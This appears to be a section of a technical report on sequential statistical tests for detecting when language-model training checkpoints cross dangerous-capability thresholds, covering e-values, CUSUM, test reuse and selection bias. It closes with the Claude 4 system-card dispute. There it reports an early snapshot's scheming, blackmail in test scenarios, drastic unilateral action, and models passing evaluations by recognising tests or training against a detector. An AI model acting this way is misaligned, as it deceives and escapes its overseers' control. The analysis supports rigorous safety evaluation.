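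A confidence sequence extends this to every possible success rate at once. It uses one imaginary gambler for each rate from 0% to 100%, each betting against a bookmaker whose odds assume that rate. The 95% confidence sequence consists of the rates whose gamblers have not yet reached $20. The gambler betting against the true rate has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching $20, so the range contains the true rate throughout the test with a probability of at least 95%. An ordinary 95% confidence interval has that probability of containing the true rate only at a single sample size fixed in advance.

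Being able to stop at any time makes the range wider. After 40 successes in 200 attempts, an ordinary 95% interval runs from about 15% to 26%, while a standard confidence sequence, with bets spread evenly over all possible success rates, runs from about 12% to 31%. The developer can raise an alarm once the whole range is above 20% and clear the model once the whole range is below it.

### Carrying evidence from one checkpoint to the next

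The gambler can carry her winnings from one checkpoint to the next. *Anytime-Valid Certification of Robustness Margins for Safe Control via E-Values* (2026) states the condition for multiplying e-values over time: each new one must have an average of at most 1 under the null hypothesis, given everything observed before it. This holds if the null hypothesis is "every checkpoint so far has a true success rate of 20% or lower", because every checkpoint then offers her a fair game or a losing one. The rates can differ between checkpoints as long as none exceeds 20%. She can also choose her stake at each checkpoint based on earlier results.

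Multiplying helps most when a model's true rate stays moderately above the threshold. Suppose the rate is 25% at four successive looks with 200 fresh tasks each, and the gambler stakes a sixteenth of her money. On average each look multiplies her money by about 4.4, so two typical looks bring her close to $20. The probability of an alarm within the four looks is close to 90%, compared with about 55% under Bonferroni's correction for ten looks, which counts each result only once.

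The tasks must be independent. If the developer reuses its questions, earlier results help predict later ones, and the average factor, given the past, can exceed 1. Suppose the developer uses the same 50 tasks at all ten looks, and the model either always solves a given task or never does. If the pool rate is 20% but the model happens to solve 13 of the 50, the e-value at each look is 1.39 for a stake of an eighth, which is weak evidence. After ten looks the product is 27, although the later looks have added no information. A model at the threshold solves 13 or more of 50 tasks about 19% of the time, so the false-alarm rate is about 19% instead of 5%.

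Putting the tasks in random order doesn't fix this. *Martingale Doppelgänger-Eval* (2026), which tests whether AI models understand price charts, makes this point about questions from the same episode. It solves the problem by calculating one e-value for each independent block and multiplying only those. If a developer makes five attempts at each of 40 tasks, each task would be one block.

The bigger weakness is that the gambler loses almost all her money on checkpoints well below the threshold. Suppose the model's true rate is 10% for the first six looks and 25% for the last four. At a stake of a sixteenth, each of the first six looks leaves her with less than a thousandth of what she had, so she ends them with about 2 × 10⁻¹⁹ dollars. The last four looks multiply this by only a few hundred. From there, she would need about 31 looks at 25% to reach $20. The product is still a valid e-value,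 but it is useless as an alarm, and a training run that starts with a weak model will normally produce this pattern.

One remedy is to divide the starting dollar into ten pots of ten cents. One pot starts betting at the first look, another at the second, and so on, so the pot that starts at look seven has lost nothing to the safe checkpoints. The total is an average of valid betting processes, so the 5% limit on false alarms still holds over the run. That pot has to grow 200-fold, which it does within the four looks about two-thirds of the time. This is better than Bonferroni's 55% but well short of the 90% available to a gambler who somehow knew when to begin. (Resetting the total to one dollar at every look, as some methods for detecting change do, gives up the limit on the overall false-alarm rate.)

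Multiplying also helps only with alarms. An alarm means that at least one checkpoint has been above the threshold, but it doesn't identify which. If the gambler bets on failures instead, the null hypothesis is that every checkpoint so far has been at or above the threshold. Rejecting it shows only that some checkpoint was below, and the current one may not be. Clearing the current checkpoint on that evidence would amount to accepting any one clearance, the policy with a 36% chance of a false clearance over ten looks. Each checkpoint therefore needs its own clearance, unless the developer assumes that a model that has become safe stays safe. *Conformal Selective Acting* (2026), a method for language models trained by reinforcement learning, relies on a similar assumption. It keeps a separate running total for each period, or epoch, and its proof requires that the range of safe settings never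 shrinks within an epoch.

### Applications to language models

By 2026 researchers were applying sequential methods to language models, mostly to save computing power. Some methods stop testing when the results show whether a model is above or below a threshold, and others stop when the estimate of its score is precise enough.

Most belong to the second group. Hsu and Shekhar (2026), in *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models*, build confidence sequences for a model's average accuracy on a fixed set of questions. Pilditch (2026), in *Knowing When to Stop*, presents optstop, a free software package from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests frontier models. Kher, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior*, estimate the number of benchmark prompts that a model has more than a given probability of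 handling correctly. Two preprints from September 2026, *Rank Confidence Sequences* and *Anytime-Valid LLM Leaderboards via Benchmark-weighted and Block-Factorized e-Processes*, apply anytime-valid methods to ranking models.

| Work | What ends the test | Tried on | Reported saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bukkapatnam and Karuturi | Threshold: the success rate is below a stated limit | Theoretical derivation and published evaluation data | Up to 40% fewer trials on average if the capability is absent |
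| *AgentAssay* | Threshold: the pass rate is acceptable or has dropped | Worked example, 90% against 80% | 52% if the agent is unchanged |
| Arviv and colleagues | Either | 206 vision-language models | 80% for a score within ±2.5 points |
| Hsu and Shekhar | Score: the range is narrow enough | Simulations with 500 questions | Varies with the setting |
| Pilditch (optstop) | Score: the range is narrow enough or has stopped shrinking | Nine settings, about 2,000 attempts each | 57% to 97% |
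| Kher and colleagues | Score: the number of prompts above a pass rate | Four benchmarks of 15 to 100 prompts | 43–44% on two agent benchmarks |

Bukkapatnam and Karuturi's sequential test comes closest to answering the question a developer faces at a capability threshold, because it starts by presuming that the model is dangerous. The 40% figure is a best case and applies to models that lack the capability.

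In one case study, Arviv and colleagues made threshold decisions about 206 real models. They discarded any model that was confidently below 60 points and measured the others to within two points. This ruled out 86 models early and used 30% of the full number of attempts, while measuring every model would have used 50%. But their threshold is a minimum standard of quality, so a wrong decision loses a usable model rather than releasing a dangerous one. Their group-sequential design also doesn't allow more looks than planned.

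The largest saving, from optstop, depends on how many attempts the evaluator had planned. Pilditch planned ten attempts at each of about 200 tasks, for three kinds of scoring and three levels of performance. By default, optstop stops when a 97% credible interval, a Bayesian range for the true score, is less than five percentage points wide. On average, scores at the stopping point differed from full-run scores by 0.006 on a scale from 0 to 1. AISI's *Optimal stopping* acknowledges that evaluators who plan fewer attempts may save less.

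A stopping rule based on precision allocates attempts poorly when the goal is to decide whether a success rate exceeds a threshold. If the attempts are independent, measuring a 5% success rate to within ±2.5 points takes about 360 of them, but a sequential clearance test against a 20% threshold would take about 40. For developers, optstop is mainly useful for saving money on scores that are already clear, which can pay for longer attempts at hard tasks. AISI has found that fixed budgets can systematically underestimate what newer models can do as agents, and some evaluations now use hundreds of millions of tokens.

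Stopping early is riskiest when successes are rare, so the software multiplies the width of the interval by five when the estimated success rate is below 1%. By a rough calculation that treats attempts as independent, testing would stop after about 70 failures in a row under the ordinary rule and about 350 under the stricter one. Even after 350 straight failures, the true success rate could still be as high as about 0.9%. The main experiment never used the stricter rule, because its lowest success rate was around 5%, but Pilditch tested the rule separately.

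Hsu and Shekhar tried to reduce the number of attempts needed by predicting which questions a new model would get right and choosing questions based on those predictions. They started from earlier models' results and updated the predictions as answers came in. Their confidence sequences remain valid even if the predictions are wrong, though the range then shrinks more slowly. In their simulations, picking questions at random was often about as good and sometimes better. That is convenient for capability tests, which need random sampling anyway. They stop testing once the range is narrow enough, but a developer could compare the same range with a threshold.

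### Whether Bayesian stopping rules need a correction

Pilditch uses Bayesian methods, as do Kher and colleagues. The tester starts with a prior, a probability distribution over the model's possible success rates, and updates it with the results to get a posterior. Pilditch cites the Stopping Rule Principle to justify stopping without any correction. After 50 successes in 200 attempts, the likelihood is p⁵⁰(1 − p)¹⁵⁰, where p is the success rate, whether the tester planned 200 attempts from the start or looked after each one and stopped there. The data affect the posterior only through the likelihood, so the posterior is also the same. Kher and colleagues also count this as an advantage over the standard intervals, which assume a fixed number of attempts.

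The objection is that a correct posterior doesn't control the false-alarm rate. Suppose a developer starts with a flat prior, which treats all success rates from 0% to 100% as equally likely, and raises an alarm whenever the posterior probability that the rate is above 20% reaches 95%. If it checks after every 40 attempts up to 200, a model with a true rate of exactly 20% sets off a false alarm about 13% of the time, by the normal approximation. With unlimited checks, a false alarm eventually becomes certain. Patra and Jha treat the Bayesian and anytime-valid guarantees as different. Bayesian probabilities are consistent given the prior and the model, but only as good as those inputs, while an anytime-valid test limits the error rate however often the tester checks.

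A Bayesian can reply that nobody tests only models at exactly 20%. If the true rates of the models a developer tests follow the prior, at least 95% of its alarms will be correct, no matter how often it looks. That is a useful property, and arguably closer to what the developer wants to know. But it depends on the prior, and a flat prior gives an untested model an 80% chance of being over the threshold, which is far too high for an early checkpoint. If a developer and a regulator disagree about the prior, they will also disagree about how likely an alarm is to be correct.

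Pilditch's own simulation is a reason for caution, because intervals with a nominal 94% probability of containing the true value did so about 80% of the time. Pilditch attributes this to small samples, and the simulation doesn't show that early stopping was responsible.

Polson and colleagues connect the two approaches through the Bayes factor, which is the ratio of the data's probability under one hypothesis to its probability under the other, each averaged over a prior. The Bayes factor is an e-value only on average over the prior for the null hypothesis. Suppose the developer gives equal prior weight to all success rates from 0% to 20% under the null and to all rates from 20% to 100% under the alternative. The average rate is 10% under the null and 60% under the alternative, so one success gives a Bayes factor of 6 and one failure gives 0.44. For a model with a 10% success rate, the average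 Bayes factor is exactly 1. For a model at 20%, which the null also includes, it is 1.56, so Ville's inequality no longer applies.

The developer can avoid this by comparing the alternative with a rate of exactly 20%. The Bayes factor then averages at most 1 if the true rate is at or below that threshold, so raising an alarm when the factor reaches 20 gives a false-alarm rate of at most 5%, whatever prior the developer chose for rates above the threshold. A poor prior only delays the alarm. This is the better option for a developer that has promised outsiders an error rate, because the promise holds even if they don't share the developer's beliefs.

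Ville's inequality doesn't show that 20 is a good cut-off for the alarm. In Polson and colleagues' analysis, the likelihood-ratio cut-off that minimises the expected loss is the prior odds that the model is safe, multiplied by the loss from a false alarm and divided by the loss from a miss. If one checkpoint in a hundred has a true success rate of 30%, the others have a rate of 20%, and a miss is a hundred times as bad as a false alarm, the best cut-off is 99 × 1/100, or about 1. After 200 attempts, 50 successes give a likelihood ratio of 1.28 and 49 give 0.74, so the best rule for a single 200-attempt test is the original alarm at 50 successes.

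## Detecting when a model crosses the threshold

The tests so far assess whether each checkpoint is above the threshold. During a training run, a developer may care more about whether the model has crossed the threshold yet, and how many looks it will take to notice. Statisticians call this problem change detection. They first encountered it in factories, where a machine drifts out of adjustment at an unknown time and inspectors see only noisy samples of its output. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) proposes monitoring deployed language models the same way, for example to detect shifts in behaviour after an update.

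### Run length and delay

Two numbers describe a change-detection rule. The average run length is the average number of looks before a false alarm if the model never crosses the threshold. The detection delay is counted here as the number of looks after the crossing, up to and including the one that raises the alarm. A stricter cut-off increases both.

In the running example, the 50-success rule has a false-alarm rate of 4.9% per look for a model at the threshold, so its average run length is 1/0.049, or about 20 looks. Raising the cut-off to 56 increases the average run length to about 244 looks. If the model jumps to a true rate of 25%, the average delay before detection is 1.9 looks with a cut-off of 50 and 5.4 with a cut-off of 56.

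Average run length suits a training run with no fixed end because the developer does not have to save part of an error budget for every future look, which is what made the cut-off in the open-ended budget keep climbing. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022), in *E-detectors*, explain that if a rule limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm, its delay typically grows with the logarithm of the time before the change, so the worst-case delay has no upper limit. A rule that limits only the frequency of false alarms can keep the same cut-off forever and detect a crossing at look 30 as quickly as one at look three. In exchange, the developer accepts that a false alarm will eventually occur, which a company that trains models all the time can plan for. At ten looks per training run, an average run length of 200 looks means roughly one false alarm in 20 training runs.

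The average run length doesn't show how often false alarms come early. Ramdas (2026), in *Universality of e-detectors for ARL control*, describes a rule that raises an alarm at the first look half the time and otherwise at the seventh. Its average run length is four looks, even though half of all runs begin with a false alarm. A developer should therefore also report the chance of a false alarm within a normal run.

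### Adding up evidence with CUSUM

A rule that uses only the latest test result discards the evidence from earlier ones. Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021), in *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*, call this "information loss" and note that it matters most when the change is small. The standard remedy is the cumulative sum procedure (CUSUM), which E. S. Page published in 1954.

CUSUM keeps a running sum of the log likelihood ratios from Wald's test, again comparing a 30% success rate with 20%. With 200 attempts, a look raises the sum if it has 50 or more successes and lowers it otherwise. Whenever the sum falls below zero, the developer resets it to zero. The alarm sounds when the sum reaches a limit, here 3.0.

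| Look | Successes in 200 attempts | Change in the sum | Sum after any reset |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31 | −10.0 | 0 |
| 2 | 38 | −6.2 | 0 |
| 3 | 53 | +1.9 | 1.9 |
| 4 | 53 | +1.9 | 3.7 (alarm) |

Neither result of 53 reaches the corrected cut-off of 56, so a developer who judged each look separately under Bonferroni's correction would have continued training. Together, the two results bring the sum past the limit. Without the resets, the sum would be −12.5 after the fourth look. The gambler had the same problem when she carried her losses from safe checkpoints into the dangerous ones. The developer can also use the last reset to estimate when the crossing happened, here between looks two and three, and so which saved copies to suspect.

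According to *Beyond boundaries* (2024), Gary Lorden was the first to frame change detection as minimising the worst-case average delay among all rules with at least a given run length, in 1971. He showed that CUSUM is close to optimal when false alarms are rare, and later work proved that a slightly modified version is exactly optimal. These results assume a fixed, known distribution before the change and another after it, whereas a model in training keeps improving before and after it crosses the threshold.

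The limit of 3.0 guarantees an average run length of at least 20 looks, because e³ is about 20. The actual average is much longer, about 215 looks for a model at exactly 20%, and the chance of a false alarm within ten looks is about 4.5%. The 56-success rule gives nearly the same protection but is slower to detect a true rate of 25%, taking 5.4 looks on average compared with 4.1 for CUSUM. At 30%, both take about 1.3. Lowering the limit almost to zero would reduce the actual run length to about 20 looks, but any look with 50 successes would then set off the alarm, which is the original one-look rule. With looks as large as 200 attempts, carrying over earlier results is useful only if the developer wants false alarms to be much rarer than one in 20 looks.

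CUSUM also depends on the rate that the developer chose as the alternative. With 30% as the alternative, the sum rises on average only if the true rate is above 24.8%. A model that crosses the threshold and settles at 22% lowers the sum by three at a typical look, so it would trigger an alarm only by chance. The developer can run a second sum alongside the first with 25% as the alternative, which rises on average if the true rate is above about 22.4%.

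### From CUSUM to e-detectors

To see where the guarantee of 20 looks comes from, suppose a new gambler arrives at every look with one dollar and bets on the model's successes from then on. As long as no checkpoint is over the threshold, none of the gamblers can expect to make a profit, so after n looks they together hold at most n dollars on average. Shin and colleagues call a running total with this property an e-detector if the property also holds when the number of looks depends on the results. If the developer stops when the total reaches $20, the average number of looks before stopping must therefore be at least 20 when no checkpoint is over the threshold.

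Adding up all the gamblers' money gives an older method, the Shiryaev–Roberts procedure. Counting only the richest gambler's money gives CUSUM, whose sum is the logarithm of that amount. The group's total is never smaller than the richest gambler's, so it reaches the $20 alarm limit at least as soon. After results of 50 and 54 successes, the richest gambler has $14 and the group has $25, so only the Shiryaev–Roberts procedure raises an alarm. Shin and colleagues recommend it over CUSUM when, as in training, the developer cannot reliably calculate an alarm limit below $20 for CUSUM.

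E-detectors suit training because they allow the model to change before it crosses the threshold. Its true rate can climb from 2% to 19% over many checkpoints, and the 20-look guarantee still holds, provided the developer draws fresh tasks each time. An average of several e-detectors is also an e-detector, so the developer can average one tuned to 25% with one tuned to 30%.

Ramdas proved that e-detectors also prevent the bad start in his example. With an alarm at $20, the chance of a false alarm by look t is at most t/20, so the limit is 5% at the first look and 50% by the tenth. To guarantee at most 5% over ten looks, the developer would have to raise the alarm to $200, and a single look would then need 60 successes to trigger it.

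A developer might prefer a rule that is more sensitive at the start, for instance just after a new stage of reinforcement learning begins. Ramdas calculates the trade-off for normally distributed measurements and an average run length of 100. Allowing a 10% chance of a false alarm at the first look raises the chance of catching an immediate change at that look from 9% to 39%. The rule must then be stricter at later looks to keep the same average run length, and the worst-case delay rises from 10.8 looks to 11.5. That seems worthwhile if the developer has a real reason to expect trouble early. An e-detector with the same average run length can't provide this early sensitivity, because it allows at most a 1% chance of a false alarm at the first look.

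### Repeating the test after an alarm

CUSUM uses later checkpoints for more evidence, but the developer can instead retest the same checkpoint. Suppose that after any result of 50 or more successes, the developer runs 200 fresh tasks and keeps the alarm only if the second result is also 50 or more. For a model at the threshold, the false-alarm rate per look falls from 4.9% to about 0.24%. The chance of detecting a model with a 30% success rate falls only from 95% to 90%, but for a model with a 25% success rate it falls from 53% to 28%.

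Lowering the second cut-off to 48, as in the retest rule for dividing an error budget, recovers some of that loss and makes the average run length about the same as CUSUM's.

| Rule | Average looks between false alarms, model at 20% | Average delay at 25% | Average delay at 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm at 50 of 200 | 20 | 1.9 | 1.1 |
| Alarm at 56 of 200 | 244 | 5.4 | 1.3 |
| CUSUM with a limit of 3.0 | 215 | 4.1 | 1.3 |
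| Retest at 50, alarm at 48 of a fresh 200 | 215 | 2.9 | 1.1 |
| Retest at 50, alarm at 50 of a fresh 200 | 410 | 3.6 | 1.1 |

The retest with a second cut-off of 48 detects a 25% model more than one look earlier than CUSUM does. The two use a similar number of attempts, roughly 890 for the retest and 830 for CUSUM, but the retest runs its extra attempts immediately, while CUSUM has to wait for more training. If looks are weeks apart, the retest is clearly better.

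The second test must use fresh tasks, since repeating the same 200 could reproduce the first result. But fresh tasks won't help if the whole pool has leaked into the training data, because both results will be inflated.

The developer also has to decide beforehand how many confirmations it needs. Bova and colleagues list motivated reasoning as a barrier to effective testing, in which staff, often under a tight deadline, dismiss early warnings as false positives and design new tests to justify the dismissal. If a team keeps asking for one more confirmation until it has four results of 50 or more, a 30% model still triggers the alarm 81% of the time, but a 25% model only 8% of the time.

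### When the tests run out above the threshold

All of these rules assume that the tasks used will reveal when a model is over the threshold. Bova and colleagues model what happens when the tests cover some levels of danger better than others. They place danger on a single scale and give the tests a sensitivity at each level, the rate at which the tests detect that a model has reached it. They estimate a model's danger as the highest level that any test has demonstrated.

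In their model, the chance that a crossing is still undetected is e^(−A), where A is the sensitivity added up over all the levels between the threshold and the AI's true level. If the sensitivity is 0.5 per unit and the AI is two units past the threshold, A is 1 and the chance is 37%. If the sensitivity is 2 per unit, A is 4 and the chance is under 2%. Tests run before the AI reaches the threshold add nothing to A.

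The simulations measure danger on a scale from 0 to 10, with the threshold at 5, and danger rises by one unit per step of AI progress. They compare a strong set of tests with a set about a quarter as sensitive.

| Tests | Chance of missing the crossing altogether | Average lag in steps, if detected |
|---|---|---|
| Strong at every level | Close to zero | 0.5 |
| Weak at every level | Just under 10% | 1.5 |
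| Strong up to level 6, very thin above it | About 10% | Just under 0.5 |
| Weak up to level 6, very thin above it | 40% | 1.27 |
| Either set, with the threshold moved above the level where testing thins out | Over 80% | About 1 |

The average lag can mislead when some crossings are never found. When the weak tests become sparser above level 6, their average lag falls from 1.5 steps to 1.27, because the crossings they had detected slowly are now missed and left out of the average. A developer that reports how quickly it caught past crossings should also estimate how many it missed.

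Bova and colleagues recommend dividing a fixed budget between tests near the model's current level and harder tests at higher levels of danger. A developer that tests only near the current level can fall behind when the model's ability grows faster than expected. If it tests only around a distant threshold, it won't see the model approaching that threshold and may have no safeguards ready.

The figures only illustrate the model, which makes two strong assumptions. It assumes that tests never give false positives, so extra testing never causes an unnecessary pause. It also assumes that a test gives the same result again unless the tests change, so a second look at the same level adds nothing. In the running example, by contrast, each look uses fresh tasks and so provides another chance to catch a dangerous model. Real test suites probably fall between these two cases. Bova and colleagues acknowledge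 that false positives are plausible in practice and that they could not yet derive sensitivities from published evaluations by Apollo Research and METR.

### Sudden jumps and gradual growth

A sudden jump in capability is easier to detect than a gradual rise, but harder for the developer to manage. If a model goes from 15% to 30% between two looks, the 50-success rule detects the change at the next look 95% of the time, the retest 93%, and the 56-success rule and CUSUM each 75%. But the earlier results would have given no warning, and no choice of cut-off can shorten the wait until the next look.

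When a model's capability grows gradually, the first looks after the crossing provide little evidence of it. Suppose the true rate is 22% at the first look past the threshold and then rises by two points per look. The average delay, by a normal approximation, is 2.5 looks for the 50-success rule, 3.2 for the retest, 3.6 for CUSUM and 3.8 for the 56-success rule. The true rate will typically be about 27% when CUSUM raises its alarm. CUSUM's memory of earlier results helps more when growth is slower. Its advantage over the 56-success rule is smaller here than for a model that stays at 25%, because a rising model soon produces a single result high enough to trigger either rule.

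Xie and colleagues describe versions of CUSUM for a system that passes through several temporary phases before settling, such as a power network after a line fails. These versions work even when the length of each phase is unknown. *Quickest Change Detection with Non-Stationary Post-Change Observations* (2021) studies measurements whose average grows exponentially after the change. The time needed to collect evidence then increases only with the logarithm of the amount required. If a capability grew like that, a stricter limit would add little delay. But a developer would have to know the shape of the growth curve in advance, and the curves of earlier models may not be a reliable guide. Bova and colleagues warn that anchoring on past trends can lead evaluators to predict a turning point too late.

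Slow growth gives the developer time to use early-warning levels below the threshold, like Google DeepMind's alert thresholds. CUSUM works equally well for these levels. The developer can run one sum against 12% and another against 20%, and attach a mild response to the first.

### Many small tests or a few large ones

If a model crosses the threshold between looks, the crossing cannot be detected until the next look, so the delay depends partly on how the looks are spaced. Suppose the developer can make 2,000 attempts over a run and spreads them evenly over two, ten or forty looks. The table gives the average share of the run that passes between a sudden jump in capability and the alarm. The two-look schedule uses a separate test at each look, and the other two use CUSUM. Under each schedule, a model at the threshold has a roughly 5% to 7% chance of triggering a false alarm per run. The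 figures are approximate and assume that testing continues at the same pace until the alarm.

| Schedule | Jump to 25% | Jump to 30% | Jump to 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 looks of 1,000 attempts | 27% | 25% | 25% |
| 10 looks of 200 attempts | 36% | 8% | 5% |
| 40 looks of 50 attempts | 35% | 9% | 1% |

Two large looks are best at detecting a model slightly over the threshold, because each attempt by a model at 25% gives so little evidence that smaller looks take a long time to accumulate enough. Part of this advantage comes from tuning CUSUM to 30%. For a jump to 30% or more, two looks are far too few, because on average a quarter of the run passes between the jump and the next test. Increasing the number of looks from ten to forty helps only when the jump is very large.

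Forty looks require a higher limit, about 4.7 instead of 3.0. If the developer kept 3.0, more than a third of runs at the threshold would have a false alarm. Raising the limit delays detection fairly little, because the delay grows only with the logarithm of the run length. With a 30% model, each attempt adds 0.028 to the sum on average, so each doubling of the guaranteed run length takes about 25 more attempts. But if testers have to fine-tune every checkpoint before they can measure its full ability, forty looks also require forty rounds of fine-tuning.

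An e-detector normally lets the chance of a false alarm grow with the number of looks. Ramdas defines a version with an "exposure clock", which lets that chance grow with the number of samples collected instead, so the false-alarm guarantee holds even if the schedule changes during the run. If the clock counts attempts and the alarm level is $40,000, the chance of a false alarm during 2,000 attempts is at most 5%, whether the developer splits them into two looks or forty, and even if it moves a look forward after a suspicious result. Because the alarm level is high, catching a 30% model takes about 380 attempts, nearly two looks of 200.

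Using the results so far to decide when to look next can also save attempts. Xie and colleagues describe procedures that use past observations to determine whether to take the next one. In one study with normally distributed measurements and moderate false-alarm rates, such a procedure cut the number of observations by more than half, while its detection delay stayed within 10% of that of a procedure that never skips. It also did substantially better than skipping observations on a schedule fixed in advance. A developer could likewise test lightly while scores are far below the threshold and more heavily as they approach it. But each skipped look lengthens the time a sudden jump would go unnoticed, so the developer still needs a maximum interval between looks, however low the last score was.

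## When training responds to the test results

The error rates given so far assume that the developer does not act on the scores. Real developers respond to them by changing the training, dropping a checkpoint or releasing a different one. In the running example, a clearance limit of 30 successes in 200 attempts wrongly clears a model at the 20% threshold at most 4.3% of the time. But that figure assumes that the developer chose the model before anyone drew the tasks and would have released either that model or none.

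Four practices violate the assumption: picking the best of several noisy results, reusing questions, changing the training after a failure, and repeating the process until something passes. Developers often combine them, but the remedies differ.

### Picking the lowest of ten scores

Suppose a developer has ten release candidates, all with a true success rate of 20%, and gives each one 200 fresh tasks. The lowest of the ten scores will average about 31 successes, or 15.6%. If the developer picks that candidate and publishes its score, the score will understate the model's true success rate by more than four percentage points on average. On another 200 fresh tasks, the same candidate would average 40 successes.

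In practice, candidates' true rates differ, so a low score partly reflects a lower true rate. If the true rates vary around 20% with a standard deviation of two points, the lowest scorer will average 14.7% on the test and have a true rate of about 18.2%. Two-thirds of its apparent advantage over the average candidate is luck. With 2,000 attempts per candidate, the lowest scorer would average 16.6% on the test and have a true rate of about 17.2%.

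The bias arises only if the developer chooses a candidate by its danger score. If the developer instead picks the candidate that writes the best code and then tests it for dangerous capabilities, the test's error rates are still correct, because chance errors in the danger test did not influence the choice.

A developer that wants to choose a candidate after the danger test can use the stricter guarantee from Farzaneh and Simeone, which is that the list of cleared candidates probably contains no unsafe one. The developer can then release any candidate on the list, such as the most useful. For ten candidates, this guarantee lowers the clearance limit from 30 successes to 25. A candidate with a true success rate of 10% would still pass about 90% of the time, but one with a rate of 15% would pass 19% of the time instead of 55%.

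### Fitting the model to the questions

Reusing one set of questions repeats the same errors in every test. If the developer also adjusts the model in response to the scores, the model can gradually fit those particular questions. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) explain in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* that a held-out test set gives a valid estimate only while the model is independent of it. Using the scores to tune settings or decide when to stop training breaks that independence, even if the model never trains on the questions.

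Feng, Pennello and colleagues (2022), in *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse*, simulated a developer who used test results to guide changes to a model. The starting model was already the best possible predictor, so any change could only make it worse. The developer changed the weights on irrelevant inputs and tested 50 modified versions on the same 100 cases. The developer learned only whether each version passed, and whenever a change passed, pushed further in the same direction.

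With no correction for repeated testing, the procedure approved at least one inferior version 75% of the time. By the end, the tests indicated that the model had improved by at least 0.02 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, but it had got worse by 0.025 on average. This result is close to a worst case, because the developer was deliberately trying to exploit the test and 100 cases is a small set. However, the developer needed only pass-or-fail answers to do it.

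### Changing the training after a failure

Suppose a developer tests a checkpoint on 200 tasks drawn from a pool of 10,000. The checkpoint solves 50 of them, and the developer trains it to refuse those 50. The model now scores close to zero on the same test, but its success rate over the whole pool has fallen only from 25% to 24.5%.

No serious developer would train a model on the exact tasks it failed, but writing new training examples that resemble those tasks is a milder version of the same thing. Testing with fresh tasks from the pool would expose training on the exact tasks. It might not expose a model that has learned to refuse anything resembling the pool but still helps a user who asks in a different way.

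The essay *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different* distinguishes training in response to a misalignment test from making repeated attempts to pass it. A model is aligned if it pursues the goals its developers intend. In the essay's example, only 10% of the available training methods produce an aligned model, and the test passes 90% of aligned models and 10% of misaligned ones. A small change to a misaligned model's weights is also enough to make it pass.

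If the developer penalises failing the test during training, misaligned models will probably learn to pass it, and the chance that the result is aligned stays near 10%. The essay presents this as a strong intuition, not a proof. If the developer saves the test for the end, discards any model that fails and starts again with another method, the chance that a passing model is aligned rises to 50%. Of 1,000 models tested this way, 90 of the 100 aligned ones would pass, as would 90 of the 900 misaligned ones.

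### Repeating until a pass

By the essay's arithmetic, a developer could discard any number of failed methods without weakening the evidence from the final pass. This holds only if the methods succeed or fail independently. A commenter objected that their results are probably correlated, because many methods will work if alignment is easy and almost none will if it is hard.

To put numbers on the objection, suppose there is a 50% chance that every method has a 20% chance of producing an aligned model, and a 50% chance that no method works at all. Each method's average chance of success is still 10%.

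| Failed attempts before the first pass | Chance that the passing model is aligned, independent methods | Chance that the passing model is aligned, correlated methods |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 5 | 50% | 34% |
| 10 | 50% | 19% |
| 20 | 50% | 3% |

If the methods are correlated, each failure is evidence that none of them works, and a model that passes after 20 failures has most likely passed by luck. Readers of a safety report therefore need to know how many attempts failed first. The essay also acknowledges that this approach gains little when good models are very rare or the test is weak. If 1% of models are aligned and an aligned model is only twice as likely to pass as a misaligned one, a model that passes has about a 2% chance of being aligned.

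Repeating capability tests also amounts to clearing a model if it passes any one of them. Fresh tasks do not help, because each new test is another chance to pass.

### The dispute over the Claude 4 system card

In May 2025, Anthropic published a system card, a report on a model's abilities and safety tests, for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Anthropic wrote, as quoted by Gruber (2025), that it tested "continuously throughout finetuning" and reported earlier trends as well as results for the final model. It found no significant signs of systematic deception or of deliberately hiding capabilities in any checkpoint it tested. These were mostly tests of behaviour, not of capability thresholds, but testing many checkpoints raises the same statistical question.

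The writer nostalgebraist doubted that this process would have stopped a misaligned model. On nostalgebraist's reading of the card, Anthropic ran the same tests on many snapshots, used the results to steer training, and implicitly kept going until enough tests passed. Any checkpoint released under such a rule will have passed enough tests, so passing is weak evidence. The released model could be the first "lucky roll" to get through these tests, and might still fail similar ones that Anthropic had not used. A model could also pass because it had learned the tested cases as special exceptions, or because it detected that it was being tested and behaved accordingly.

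*Notes on Claude 4 system card* reports that Apollo Research, an outside organisation that tests models for deception, assessed one early snapshot. Anthropic described the assessment as a way to reduce blind spots in its own work. Apollo found so much scheming that it advised against deploying that snapshot, even inside Anthropic. Apollo did not test the released model. Anthropic believed a second assessment would have had more reassuring results, but nostalgebraist pointed out that a company would naturally believe that if it had kept adjusting the model until its own tests looked good.

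One of the card's co-authors replied that this misdescribed the process. The team had relied mostly on adaptive methods, such as automated searches for inputs that make the model misbehave, and had no fixed set of questions to train towards. It had also left some of the problems it found largely alone. The model sometimes resorted to blackmail in test scenarios, for example, and the team did not understand why. Apart from some general measures to improve the model's behaviour, it made no attempt to fix this, because training on examples just like the test would have been too narrow a patch. (The co-author first said the same of the model's tendency to take drastic action on its own initiative, then corrected this, since the team had tried something, though it probably had little effect.)

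The co-author accepted the description for routine behaviours, such as refusing harmful requests, and conceded that even with adaptive testing, a developer could repeat the cycle until its best testers no longer found anything. The co-author thought the team had not gone very far in that direction for this release, but was "genuinely unsure" whether Claude Opus 4 had important misaligned behaviours that the audit missed.

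Another co-author called the assessment an incomplete pilot and gave a different stopping rule. The team continued until it was reasonably confident that no remaining problem was severe enough to justify delaying the launch. It shifted its attention away from tests that had already informed the training, but it kept no test completely untouched until the end. The co-author also argued that the snapshots strengthened the evidence, because a deceptive model would very probably have slipped up at some earlier stage.

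That last argument is sound but incomplete. A developer that tests ten checkpoints and reports only one is selecting its result, while one that reports all ten gives outsiders more evidence than a single final test could. But the co-author still has a stopping rule, which is to weigh the drawbacks of delay against the seriousness of the known problems. Nobody can calculate how often such a rule would pass an unsafe model.

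Both co-authors said that the alignment assessment was not meant as a safety case. The first said the case for releasing the model rested on its capabilities being limited, even if it were trying its hardest or someone with basic technical training were misusing it. That makes the capability tests more important, and also whether training had responded to them too.

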